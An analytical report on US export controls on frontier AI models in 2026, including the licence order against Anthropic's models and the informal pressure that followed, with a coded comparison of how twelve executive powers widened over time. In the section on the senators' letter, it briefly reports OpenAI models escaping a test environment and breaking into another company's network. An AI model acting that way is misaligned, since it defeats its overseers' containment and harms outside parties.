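The EAR do not cover software that its maker has published, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this exception as a plausible defense for Anthropic because its product was open to the public. That defense is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument on release, which is that a customer who uses Fable 5 learns nothing about the underlying software. If so, selling access to millions of customers has hardly published it. Developers who post their weights for anyone to download have a much stronger claim to the exception.

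The administration could have tried IEEPA instead. It covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment bars the President from regulating informational materials under IEEPA, and a model's answers look much like informational materials. ECRA has no such exemption. The existing emergency over foreign technology would not have helped much, since President Trump aimed it at products coming into the country, so the government would have needed to declare a new emergency or strain an old one. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

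### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and that it was regulating informational materials. Anthropic did not join the suit. Like most buyers whose deals CFIUS reviews, it had more to gain from talks than from a ruling.

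Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never ruled on the order. Legion would have struggled anyway under the strict standard that the federal appeals court in Washington applied in *Changji Esquel*. The argument about online access depends on how to read BIS's own regulations, which leaves the agency room to interpret them. The skipped comment period would have been the stronger argument because Congress wrote that step into the statute.

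### GPT-5.6

In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to those partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

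Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown, and that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The request was therefore not simply a by-product of the order against Anthropic, which weakens the suspicion that the June order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute. That suspicion had some support, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

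Anthropic received an order after it turned down a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI decided how to respond to a request it had received, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Nobody has reported an explicit threat to OpenAI, but Anthropic's experience may have made one unnecessary.

In July, after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced a general release. A source described this to Axios as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model.

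The denial is accurate about the June executive order, which rules out compulsory preclearance, but it does not describe what happened to Anthropic, which for 18 days needed a licence to serve foreign customers. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

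### Who chooses the early users

Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme that gave security teams early access to powerful models, and each had chosen its own members. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people told CNBC in mid-July that the administration was now dictating which companies could take part. One of them expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner. The White House had just launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse in which officials and companies find and fix software flaws together. One source said it would also put the White House in charge of who could use new models.

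A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases. The sources were anonymous and partly predicting, so their claim is weaker evidence than Lutnick's annex of 26 June, in which the government named the permitted users. The executive order also invites developers to work with officials to choose partners. The two sides may be describing the same meetings but disagreeing about whether a company could refuse.

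In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, who heads BIS, the agency that runs export controls, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who ignore the route in the executive order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. The process he described is voluntary, but developers can be penalized for staying out of it. He also expected more rules on frontier releases.

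### Congress asks for standards

In a letter of 18 June, House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had written to any other developer, and who would decide when access could return. On 3 August five senators sent a longer list of questions to six senior officials. According to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), they asked what legal authority covered changes to a model that officials sought informally, "including where the prospect of an export control" accompanied the request.

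The senators wanted the government to act under a framework set in statute. They wrote that it could not be passive, citing an incident in July when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. But they argued that unpredictable interventions would push customers towards Chinese models. Anthropic had taken a similar position on the day of the shutdown, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

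Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. China was also tightening its control over frontier models by July, according to *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026). After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model that month, even Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned that America would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

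### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that Trump called "morally binding", which implies that it can't be enforced in court. In October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is a vice chair. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

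The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Developers therefore face a demand to report incidents, but no published federal rule defines an incident or sets a deadline.

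The day after that meeting, Michael told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited the encryption controls as a precedent, which is an odd choice because the government later gave most of them up. Lutnick had justified the June letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Michael extended the purpose of the power to dealing with companies that do not cooperate with the government.

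### Coding the aftermath

| Step, 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|
| 12 June: licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 goes first to approved partners | Request, two weeks after an order against a competitor |
| 26 June: Mythos 5 freed for named users | Order, narrowed |
| 30 June: Anthropic's promises on future models | Commitment, with the order in reserve |
| July: officials reportedly choose early users | Disputed |
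| September: accord on superintelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| October: task force tells developers to report incidents | Demand without a published rule |

Only the two entries marked as orders used a legal power, and both concerned the same company and the same two models. The first use was narrow, with one stated ground, one developer and one class of item.

| Dimension | Letter of 12 June | Orders since then | Requests and commitments since then |
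|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds | Risk of foreign military intelligence use | None added | Hacking ability in general, failure to cooperate |
| Kinds of target | One developer | None added | OpenAI, signatories of the accord |
| Kinds of item | Two released models | None added | Unreleased models |
| Territorial reach | Foreign nationals everywhere | None added | American users as well |
| Duration | Until further notice | Ended after 18 days | Extends to future models |
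| Legal form | Private letter | Withdrawn, no rule | Private letter, pledge, task force charter |

Under the coding rule, the power has not widened, and the case stays open until June 2036. The requirement has contracted on net for now, since it applies to nobody. That contraction applies more to the requirement than to the power behind it, because Commerce has not given up its reading of ECRA and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls.

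### Whether informal control grew

If officials' requests are counted, the same six months show a rapid expansion. Within two weeks, officials had influenced a second developer and a model that was not yet on sale. The limits on GPT-5.6 also kept out most American customers, whom the June letter had affected only by accident. Export controls give Commerce no obvious way to choose between two American companies that want the same product.

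Some of this growth would probably have happened without the letter. Trump had signed the voluntary framework ten days earlier, and developers had been submitting models for testing for some time and had their own reasons to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that pressure simply replaced the formal order, because OpenAI accepted its limits four days before Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5.

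The evidence that the letter made a difference is strongest for Anthropic. The company made written commitments about future models, and Lutnick told it in writing that the controls could return if it broke them. For OpenAI the evidence is circumstantial. For other developers, the evidence is what Kessler and Michael said. Both were plainly willing to have developers believe that a refusal could bring a letter. It is unknown whether that threat would hold up in court, because the only lawsuit ended before a ruling. A developer with a product launch at stake may comply anyway, because even an unlawful order could keep a model off the market for weeks before a judge lifted it.

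## How often narrow first uses widened

The table below compares twelve first uses under the coding rule, the most recent being the June 2026 order on AI models. It leaves out Roosevelt's 1933 bank closure, which was not narrow. It also leaves out rules that count as widening only on paper, such as the control on model weights and the Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended within weeks.

The first five columns give the year the government first widened the power on each dimension. "Late" means the change came more than ten years after the first use, so the rule does not count it. A dash means no change.

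| First use | Grounds | Targets | Items | Territory | Duration | Legal form | Years to first widening | Later narrowing | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA sanctions, 1979 | 1985 | 1980 | 1980 | 1985 | – | Order | 0.4 | Information exempted, 1988 and 1994 | Wider |
| Presidential bans on takeovers, 1990 | Late, 2012 | Late, 2012 | – | Late, 2018 | – | Order | 22.6 | Duty to disclose evidence, 2014 | Wider |
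| Commercial encryption under the EAR, 1996 | – | – | – | – | – | Rule | – | Most limits dropped, 1998–2000 | Narrower |
| Entity List, 1997 | Late, 2008 | Late, 2019 | – | Doubtful, 1998 | – | Rule, then statute | 11.5 | Listings paused, 2025–26 | Wider |
| IEEPA technology bans, 2020 | – | – | 2024 | 2024 | – | Order, then rule | 3.9 | First two bans blocked, 2020 | Wider |
| Foreign-made goods for listed firms, 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | – | 2022 | – | Rule | 1.5 | Fewer parties since 2025 | Wider |
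| Intrusion software, 2021 | – | – | – | – | – | Rule | – | – | Open |
| AI chips, 2022 | Doubtful, 2022 | 2023 | 2022 | 2023 | – | Letter, then rule | 0.1 | Some sales to China allowed, 2025–26 | Wider |
| Outbound investment, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | Order, then statute | – | – | Open |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | 2025 | – | – | 2025 | – | Order | 0.2 | Struck down, 2026 | Ended |
| Golden share in US Steel, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | Agreement | – | – | Open |
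| AI models, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Letter | – | Withdrawn after 18 days | Open, not in force |

### The tallies

Within ten years, the government widened five of the twelve powers on at least one dimension: IEEPA sanctions, the technology bans, the rule on foreign-made goods, the chip controls and the IEEPA tariffs. Three others did not widen in that time, and four cases are still open. The rate is therefore five of the eight cases with a result, or 63 per cent.

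Three powers widened on at least three of the five scored dimensions. Three widened in their legal grounds, or four if the human rights abuses that officials cited in October 2022 count as a new ground for the chip controls. None widened in duration, because officials rarely set an end date that they could overrun.

Seven of the eight narrow first uses eventually widened, all except encryption. Five widened within the ten-year limit, taking between six weeks and just under four years, with a median of five months. The Entity List and the takeover bans took more than ten years.

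The tariffs and the controls on encryption and AI models now reach less far than when they were first used. The chip controls are harder to judge, because officials have eased limits on some sales to China while extending restrictions to more countries and to rented computing.

### Codings that could go the other way

The Entity List is the case most likely to be miscoded. Commerce added Indian and Pakistani entities in late 1998, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. A strict reader could call that new territory and change the coding from no to yes, although the grounds for listing stayed the same until 2008.

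Encryption may not belong in the count, because the 1996 rule was arguably too broad to call a narrow first use. It covered one class of items, but it applied to customers almost everywhere and served both the intelligence agencies and the police.

Two of the yes answers are also open to challenge. The extension to foreign-made goods could count as late growth of the Entity List, not a separate first use. The first IEEPA tariffs may not have been narrow, since they covered most goods from three of America's largest trading partners and the orders mentioned migration as well as drugs. If both cases are excluded and the other codings stand, three of six widened. If instead the Entity List is recoded as a yes and encryption is excluded, six of seven did.

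A larger problem is that a power first used less than ten years ago can be counted only if it has already widened, because it is too early to count it as one that didn't. If none of the four undecided powers widens within ten years of its first use, the share that widened falls to five of twelve. Of the four powers first used at least ten years ago, only IEEPA sanctions widened within ten years.

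### Powers that stayed small or unused

Most of these powers attracted attention because they grew, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often first uses widen. IEEPA is the most frequently used of 123 emergency statutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Law firms and journalists write little about statutes that nobody invokes. Decisions not to act are also easy to miss. In October 2026 the administration closed an investigation into imported wind turbines without a new tariff, although Commerce had found a national security risk, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026).

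A fairer test needs to include some powers that officials seldom used or let lapse. One candidate is a January 2020 export control on software that trained neural networks to find objects such as vehicles and houses in satellite images. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence to export the software anywhere except Canada.

BIS put the software in a temporary category called 0Y521, which it had created in 2012 for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but fit no existing entry on its control list. The classification lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice if the government has proposed an international control, and after that only if the head of the agency finds that national security or foreign policy requires it.

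The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) renewed the software control in 2021 and again in 2022, the second time until 6 January 2023. In its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), BIS explained that the pandemic had kept the Wassenaar Arrangement from properly considering the American proposal. The renewals extended how long the control lasted but left the definition of the software unchanged, so a stricter count of widened cases can exclude this one.

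This small case also makes the order against Anthropic harder to classify. BIS described the software control as consistent with ECRA's section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick later cited in his letter. If the control was the first use of that section, the letter widened that use from one image-analysis tool to two general-purpose models. But BIS created the temporary category six years before Congress passed ECRA, and the expert who spoke to Reuters called the letter the section's first use. Treating the control and the letter as separate cases is therefore reasonable, though it could be wrong.

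### Two dormant tariff powers

The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes five statutes that let the executive impose tariffs. At the start of 2026, no President had used two of them, Section 338 (which dates from 1930) and Section 122 (the balance-of-payments power). They were good examples of powers that had never expanded, but President Trump had used both by the end of July.

His first use of Section 122 was a worldwide surcharge, so it does not count as a narrow first use. The surcharge expired on 24 July, at the 150-day limit.

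Section 338 allows duties of up to 50 per cent on goods from a country that discriminates against American commerce. ABC News' *Untested in court, Trump's new tariffs on Canada raise legal questions* (2026) cites State Department records showing that officials considered using it against Spain in 1932 and China in 1949. Trump was the first to use it, on 20 July 2026, when he imposed duties on about $20 billion of imports from Canada over its treatment of American cars, alcohol and dairy products. This first use was narrow if discrimination counts as a single ground.

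Fifty days later Trump signed five more proclamations. According to the law firm Dorsey (2026), two changed the lists of taxed goods, and three banned imports including alcoholic drinks, certain dairy products and motorcycle products. Trump cited Canada's retaliation as another reason for the bans. Under the White House's *Excluding Certain Canadian Products from Importation into the United States* (2026), some goods moved from the 50 per cent duty to a ban. In October he took 22 tariff lines off the lists and added about 100.

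This case counts as widened because the second step turned a tax into a ban and added a ground. The administration can argue that it only followed the statute. The White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026) notes that Section 338 lets a President amend a proclamation when the public interest requires it, and exclude goods if the other country maintains or increases its discrimination. Congress therefore planned in 1930 for a second step.

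The courts may yet reverse this use of Section 338. Some lawyers argue that later trade laws have superseded the section. Others argue that it allows only duties that offset the harm done, and that the administration never calculated that harm and taxed unrelated goods such as hockey sticks. A company or group of importers would have to win one of these arguments, and The Canadian Press' *New lawsuit filed challenging Trump’s tariffs on Canada* (2026) reported a suit in the Court of International Trade in October.

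### Lapsed emergencies and the corrected share

The last two cases in the comparison group are the 2020 emergencies over the electricity grid and critical minerals, which Presidents later let lapse. Both count as cases that did not widen, even though they are less than ten years old, because any new restriction would need a new declaration. According to the Brennan Center, Trump extended the January 2025 energy emergency to mineral production that March and relied on it for the grid in April. Those orders dealt with domestic production and reliability, whereas the 2020 emergencies had targeted foreign suppliers.

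Two of the four narrow cases in the comparison group widened, one of them only in duration. Adding these four cases only slightly lowers the share of narrow first uses that widened, because Section 338, which a researcher in 2025 would have picked as a power that never grows, widened faster than most of the famous powers.

| Set of cases | Widened within ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main table, cases with a result | 5 of 8 | 63% |
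| Same, doubtful codings all against widening | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Same, doubtful codings all for widening | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Main table, open cases counted as a no | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Main table, powers at least ten years old | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Cases with a result plus comparison group | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Same, not counting duration | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Individual IEEPA emergencies at least ten years old | 10 of 51 | 20% |

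The last row is least affected by selection bias, because the Brennan Center lists every emergency, including obscure ones. Presidents had declared 51 IEEPA emergencies by December 2016, and the list records an expansion within ten years for ten of them. Counting every later amendment, even administrative ones, and adding the first Iran emergency raises the number to 21, or 41 per cent. These figures can't be averaged with those in the rows above, because they describe individual measures rather than whole powers.

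Someone who studied only the emergencies in force today would overestimate how often emergencies expand. On the same list, presidents expanded four of the 33 emergencies that have clearly ended, or 12 per cent, and 14 of the other 46, or 30 per cent. Part of the gap arises because an emergency that lasts longer has more time to expand.

### Published measurements

Nobody seems to have published a count, across several powers, of how often narrow first uses widened. The closest work, by Casey and colleagues, covers only IEEPA. It traced the targets and stated reasons of the emergencies and executive orders that cite the statute, and the Conference Board's *National Emergencies* summarises the results. Presidents issued about 4.5 executive orders citing IEEPA a year between 1990 and January 2024. Early orders gave short reasons tied to a place, such as the situation in Iran. Later ones also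 cited human rights abuses, slavery and the denial of religious freedom, and most of the orders that mention human rights date from the past two decades. Presidents also increasingly targeted groups, companies and individuals, although most emergencies still concerned hostile states.

Those findings agree with the table on IEEPA's grounds and targets, but they can't confirm the overall share because they cover the most used statute and have no comparison group. Lei and colleagues' study of the Entity List has the same limit, though the low share of weapons-related listings it found fits the late widening of the list's grounds.

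In a two-year project that ended in December 2018, Brennan Center researchers catalogued every statutory power that a national emergency makes available and identified when Presidents had invoked each one. The project did not measure the scope of each use, but it covered dormant powers as well as frequently used ones. A better study could apply the coding rule to the whole catalogue instead of to a dozen chosen cases.

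### Cases that are not independent

Of the twelve rows in the main table, four come from IEEPA, six from the export regulations and two from CFIUS. These three bodies of law overlap, since six of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list existed only to keep the export regulations in force. Several cases also targeted Chinese technology companies. The bans on TikTok and WeChat and the extension of controls to Huawei's foreign-made goods both date from August 2020, when the Trump administration was acting against such companies in several ways. Eight results from these cases therefore provide less evidence than eight unrelated results would.

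A power can also expand because another has been restricted. Liu (2026), in *No More IEEPA Tariffs?*, examines six legal tools that the administration has used or could use to replace the tariffs it lost in *Learning Resources*. The replacement was nearly complete within months. When the Section 122 surcharge expired, the administration imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 trading partners that supply 99 per cent of American imports, according to Wiseman and Anderson (2026), in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices, and its official reason was that those partners had not adequately enforced bans on goods made with forced labour.

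The table correctly records the end of the IEEPA tariffs, but importers kept paying tariffs under other laws. IEEPA also still had some effect on imports, as Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the Court of International Trade let Trump use it to end duty-free entry for low-value goods. A narrowing in one row is therefore weak evidence that the government intervened less overall.

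All the cases are American, so the shares may not hold in countries where courts or legislatures constrain the executive differently.

Private letters distort the count too. The chip letters of August 2022 are in the table because Nvidia and AMD told their investors about them. BIS may have sent other letters and later dropped them without anyone outside the recipient companies knowing. Those would be narrow first uses that never widened. BIS may also have quietly sent a letter's terms to more companies, but the coding rule does not count adding firms of the same kind as widening. The missing letters therefore probably make the share that widened too high.

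## What predicts widening, and what stops it

Counting the comparison group, seven of the twelve narrow first uses with a known result widened within ten years. Knowing what separated those seven from the other five could make forecasts more accurate than relying on that average. Scholars have debated since the 1980s whether government grows in crises and never fully shrinks back. Others have collected data on how emergencies and sanctions end around the world. Most of this work concerns whole governments or foreign constitutions, so more specific explanations need testing on the American cases.

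### The ratchet debate

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet hypothesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the US government grew suddenly at the start of each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth. In his account, government could also grow slowly in calm years, and each crisis would lift it onto a higher path.

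Higgs cared more about the scope of government authority than about its budget. Hiring more soldiers at market wages raises spending, while conscripting them extends the government's power over its citizens. He suggested that officials turn to commands in a crisis because people notice a tax bill more readily than a hidden cost. Some of the authority outlasts the crisis because the new agencies and legal precedents remain and people have got used to it.

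The argument about hidden costs applies well to sanctions and export controls. The Commerce Department needs no money from Congress to stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China, and Nvidia bears the loss. Attia and Grauvogel (2019) similarly note in *Easier In Than Out* that governments have to budget for military missions, while the costs of sanctions are less direct.

Economists have challenged the hypothesis mainly with figures on spending. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he controlled for war-related spending and the similarity of each year's budget to the last, he could clearly identify only the First World War and Depression ratchets. Both were closely associated with a lasting rise in the growth rate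 of spending early in the twentieth century, so he thought the more important question was why the trend had changed. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, even though it avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression.

Higgs replied in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists had mistaken a hypothesis about power for one about spending. He cited a biography of Henry Stimson, Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945, for the claim that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans a lasting taste for power. Higgs's distinction is a fair answer to Holcombe, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test because nobody has a yearly measure of the scope of government authority.

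In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Posner and Vermeule doubt the theory that each emergency leaves the executive stronger than before. They were writing about civil liberties, and opponents of judicial deference to the executive in emergencies had used the theory to support their case. Posner and Vermeule argue that it lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise and prevent them from falling. They think technology and population change better explain the long growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights may have expanded over time too.

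Two of the American powers have rules that make them easier to extend than to cut back. Departments can add a firm to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it. A President can declare an IEEPA emergency alone, while Congress needs two thirds of both houses to end one over a veto. These rules mostly obstruct outsiders who want to shrink a power, and a President who wants to cut back can still do so. At least 33 of the 79 IEEPA emergencies have ended, all because Presidents revoked them or let them lapse.

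The growth of a power also doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Counting how often powers widened can't answer that question. Congress expanded CFIUS's powers four times, and each law may have been a sensible response to the deals that prompted it.

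The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the expansion of some powers but not others. Within weeks, President Bush extended terrorism sanctions and Congress enlarged IEEPA, but a senator's call for new controls on encryption found no support. Even if Higgs is right about government as a whole, his hypothesis does not predict which powers will grow.

### Emergencies and sanctions in other countries

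Research by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt on states of emergency worldwide covers only emergency clauses in constitutions. They leave out ordinary statutes because governments can change these too easily to be bound by them (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024, *Introduction*). IEEPA is a statute, so their findings apply to it only by analogy.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*) measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly. Countries took longer if their constitutions gave the executive more additional power during an emergency, and some may never have fully returned in practice. These findings count against the idea that emergencies always expand executive power permanently, but they are consistent with this happening where the executive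 has more to gain.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the procedure was easier, but not over political turmoil. Their *Emergencies* (2022) found that easier declaration was associated with more damage to basic human rights after natural disasters. Their *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), which covered 79 countries, found that governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected voters to dislike them. Few voters notice a sanctions emergency, so elections probably restrain the use of IEEPA less.

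Governments also find ways round strict procedures. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) reports that many used executive decrees in place of a state of emergency during the pandemic. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some governments ignored the extra step. President Trump similarly switched to another trade law on the day he lost his IEEPA tariffs, though that move was lawful on its face.

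Research on sanctions is closer to the American powers, and most sanctions do end. Attia and Grauvogel's 2019 data covered 292 cases since 1990, 150 of them started by the United States, and senders had lifted about 85 per cent by 2018. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) describes a larger dataset of 399 cases, of which senders had lifted more than 73 per cent. Fewer than half of the endings in the earlier data followed any real concession by the target. One large group of cases began in 2003, when the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries to make them grant Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. President Obama lifted sanctions of this kind against 44 countries in 2009, within months of taking office.

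American sanctions last longest, at eight years on average, against seven for the United Nations and six for the European Union. Only 5 per cent of US decisions include an expiry date and about 10 per cent a review provision, and more than a third set no clear objective. These gaps in design may not explain why US sanctions last so long, because most UN cases have both review provisions and clear conditions for relief, and they last almost as long.

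The 2023 study found that sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring, and ended sooner when it had stated clear conditions for lifting them. A change of goals resembles a new legal ground under the coding rule, so widening and long duration probably go together. Widening need not be the cause, because a longer dispute gives a government more time to think of new demands. Governments may also write clear conditions mainly for disputes they expect to settle.

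*How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) reviews the usual explanations for why sanctions persist or end. In these explanations, leaders keep sanctions because they have already paid to impose them or would lose face at home if they lifted them. They drop sanctions when business complaints build up or a new government takes over. The review concerns measures against states, so it applies better to IEEPA than to controls on products.

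### Conditions that might drive widening

An executive that can act alone should be able to widen a power sooner. Casey and colleagues describe how Presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often acted in a crisis without authority, risked impeachment and personal liability, and hoped that Congress would approve afterwards. Modern Presidents usually have a statute that already authorizes them to act.

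All twelve powers let the executive act alone, including the five that did not widen, so this can't explain why only some widened. It does help explain how quickly they widened. Six of the seven that widened grew in more than duration. Four of those six did so within six months, under the President who first used them. President Biden widened the other two, which Trump had started, so a change of party did not prevent widening in those cases. By contrast, CFIUS's jurisdiction grew mostly through laws passed up to 15 years apart. Acting alone also lets the executive narrow controls quickly, as the Clinton administration did when it relaxed encryption controls without waiting for Congress.

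Automatic renewal keeps a power available until officials find a new use for it. According to the Brennan Center, President Bush's 2001 emergency over the western Balkans was still in force when President Biden expanded it in 2021 and again in January 2025. The Sudan emergency of 1997 grew twice in 2006, shrank in January 2017 and grew again in 2023. The Brennan Center also notes that IEEPA sanctions have no clear measures of success or failure, so officials have no obvious point at which to stop.

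Renewal predicts how long a power lasts better than it predicts whether the power will grow. Most renewed emergencies never grew. BIS wrote the chip controls as rules with no end date, so they had no renewal procedure, yet they widened repeatedly. Time limits seem to have more effect when extending a measure takes more than a President's notice. BIS let its control on satellite-image software lapse after two renewals, and the Section 122 surcharge expired on its 150th day.

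Officials may well find it easy to restrict foreign targets because those targets have no vote, but the cases can't show this, since all twelve powers were aimed at foreign parties or trade with them. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule doubt the related legal argument that courts should give foreigners special protection in emergencies. The cases do differ in how many Americans share the burden. TikTok and WeChat both had large numbers of American users, and some of those users sued and won.

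Evasion seems to lead officials to widen the rules when they can still control the workaround, and to retreat when they can't. Each time Nvidia designed a chip just under the limit, or Chinese buyers found another route, BIS rewrote the chip rules to cover it. It could do this because chip factories abroad depended on American equipment. When foreign programmers added encryption to American software, officials had no way to extend the controls to them, since the mathematics was public and the work needed nothing that only Americans could supply.

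Sanctions scholars have instead found that third countries that keep trading with a target, which they call "black knights", reduce its incentive to concede, so the sanctions last longer. Evasion also played little part in several of the expansions. Carter extended the Iran measures while Tehran still held the hostages. BIS extended its rule on foreign-made goods from Huawei to Russian military users because Russia invaded Ukraine.

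Codification usually comes too late to help forecast expansion. Congress approved Roosevelt's bank closure after he had ordered it, and in 2018 it put the export regulations into permanent law after decades of use. That statute covered both the Entity List and the encryption rules, but only the Entity List kept growing. A more useful early sign is which way Congress is already pushing. Lawmakers wanted more sanctions on South Africa than Reagan did in 1985, and the House voted to control remote access to chips ten months before BIS restricted it. Members were already proposing to loosen encryption controls when Commerce took them over in 1996. The tariffs don't fit this pattern, because members had proposed bills to prevent them and Trump still extended them within two months.

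Court deference is a poor predictor of widening because judges usually rule years after it happens. The tariffs spread in two months, and the Supreme Court stopped them a year later. Deference also does not make a President use a power. Courts cannot review a President's decision to block a takeover, yet 22 years passed between the first order blocking one and the second.

### Conditions that might stop it

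Controls on a product that buyers can get elsewhere hurt American sellers without denying much to the target. Encryption is the clearest example, though officials ignored foreign competition for years and loosened the controls quickly only when the European Union freed its own exports. Foreign competition did not stop the Entity List from growing. Until 2020 a foreign supplier could usually replace an American one for ordinary goods, but BIS kept adding names because each one took only one customer from exporters.

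There is better evidence that broad opposition from domestic industry limits widening. The encryption rules reduced sales for much of the American computer industry. BIS gave up its 2015 draft rule on intrusion software a little over two months after publishing it because security researchers and technology companies objected together. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from technology companies and allied governments. Nvidia is far richer than most of the 2015 objectors, but it won only partial relief. The industry was divided, and some American AI developers wanted tighter controls. The tariffs are again an exception. Importers across the economy paid them, but the President kept them until he lost in court.

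Constitutional rights have usually limited part of a power and left the rest intact. Programmers got special terms for free source code, and WeChat's users kept their app. The Ralls ruling entitled foreign buyers to reasons and a chance to reply, but it did not limit which deals a President can block. A right that protects Americans' speech also offers little to a foreign company that only wants to buy machinery.

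Retaliation led the administration to pull back in one case and go further in another. After China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers could not easily replace, the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule. When Canada retaliated against the Section 338 duties, Trump cited the retaliation as a reason to turn some of those duties into import bans. The outcome probably depends on how much damage the other state can do and how soon, but two cases are not enough to establish that.

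Once officials treat a control as something to trade, they will often ease it in exchange for concessions. They lifted controls on chip-design software during talks with Beijing and allowed H20 sales in return for a share of revenue. But such trades affect how officials use a power more than how far it extends, and can even encourage them to write new controls so that they have more to offer. According to Clingendael's *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), governments also have to balance reversibility against credibility. A foreign government has little reason to make concessions for relief that Washington can withdraw the next week, but officials who can't restore a control lose leverage.

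A court ruling that the statute does not cover a measure had the largest effect of any check, as the tariffs ended the same day. The statute's text and history gave some warning that the government could lose, but the outcome was not obvious, since three justices accepted the government's reading. Losing in court does not always stop a power from expanding. Judges blocked the first two bans under the technology emergency, on TikTok and WeChat, but Commerce later applied the same emergency to antivirus software and cars.

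### The Entity List and encryption controls compared

Commerce took over commercial encryption controls in December 1996 and launched the Entity List five weeks later, in February 1997. The same bureau ran both under the same regulations and President. By 2025, exporters could ship most encryption products abroad under broad exceptions, while BIS had added thousands of entries to the Entity List.

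| | Encryption controls | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
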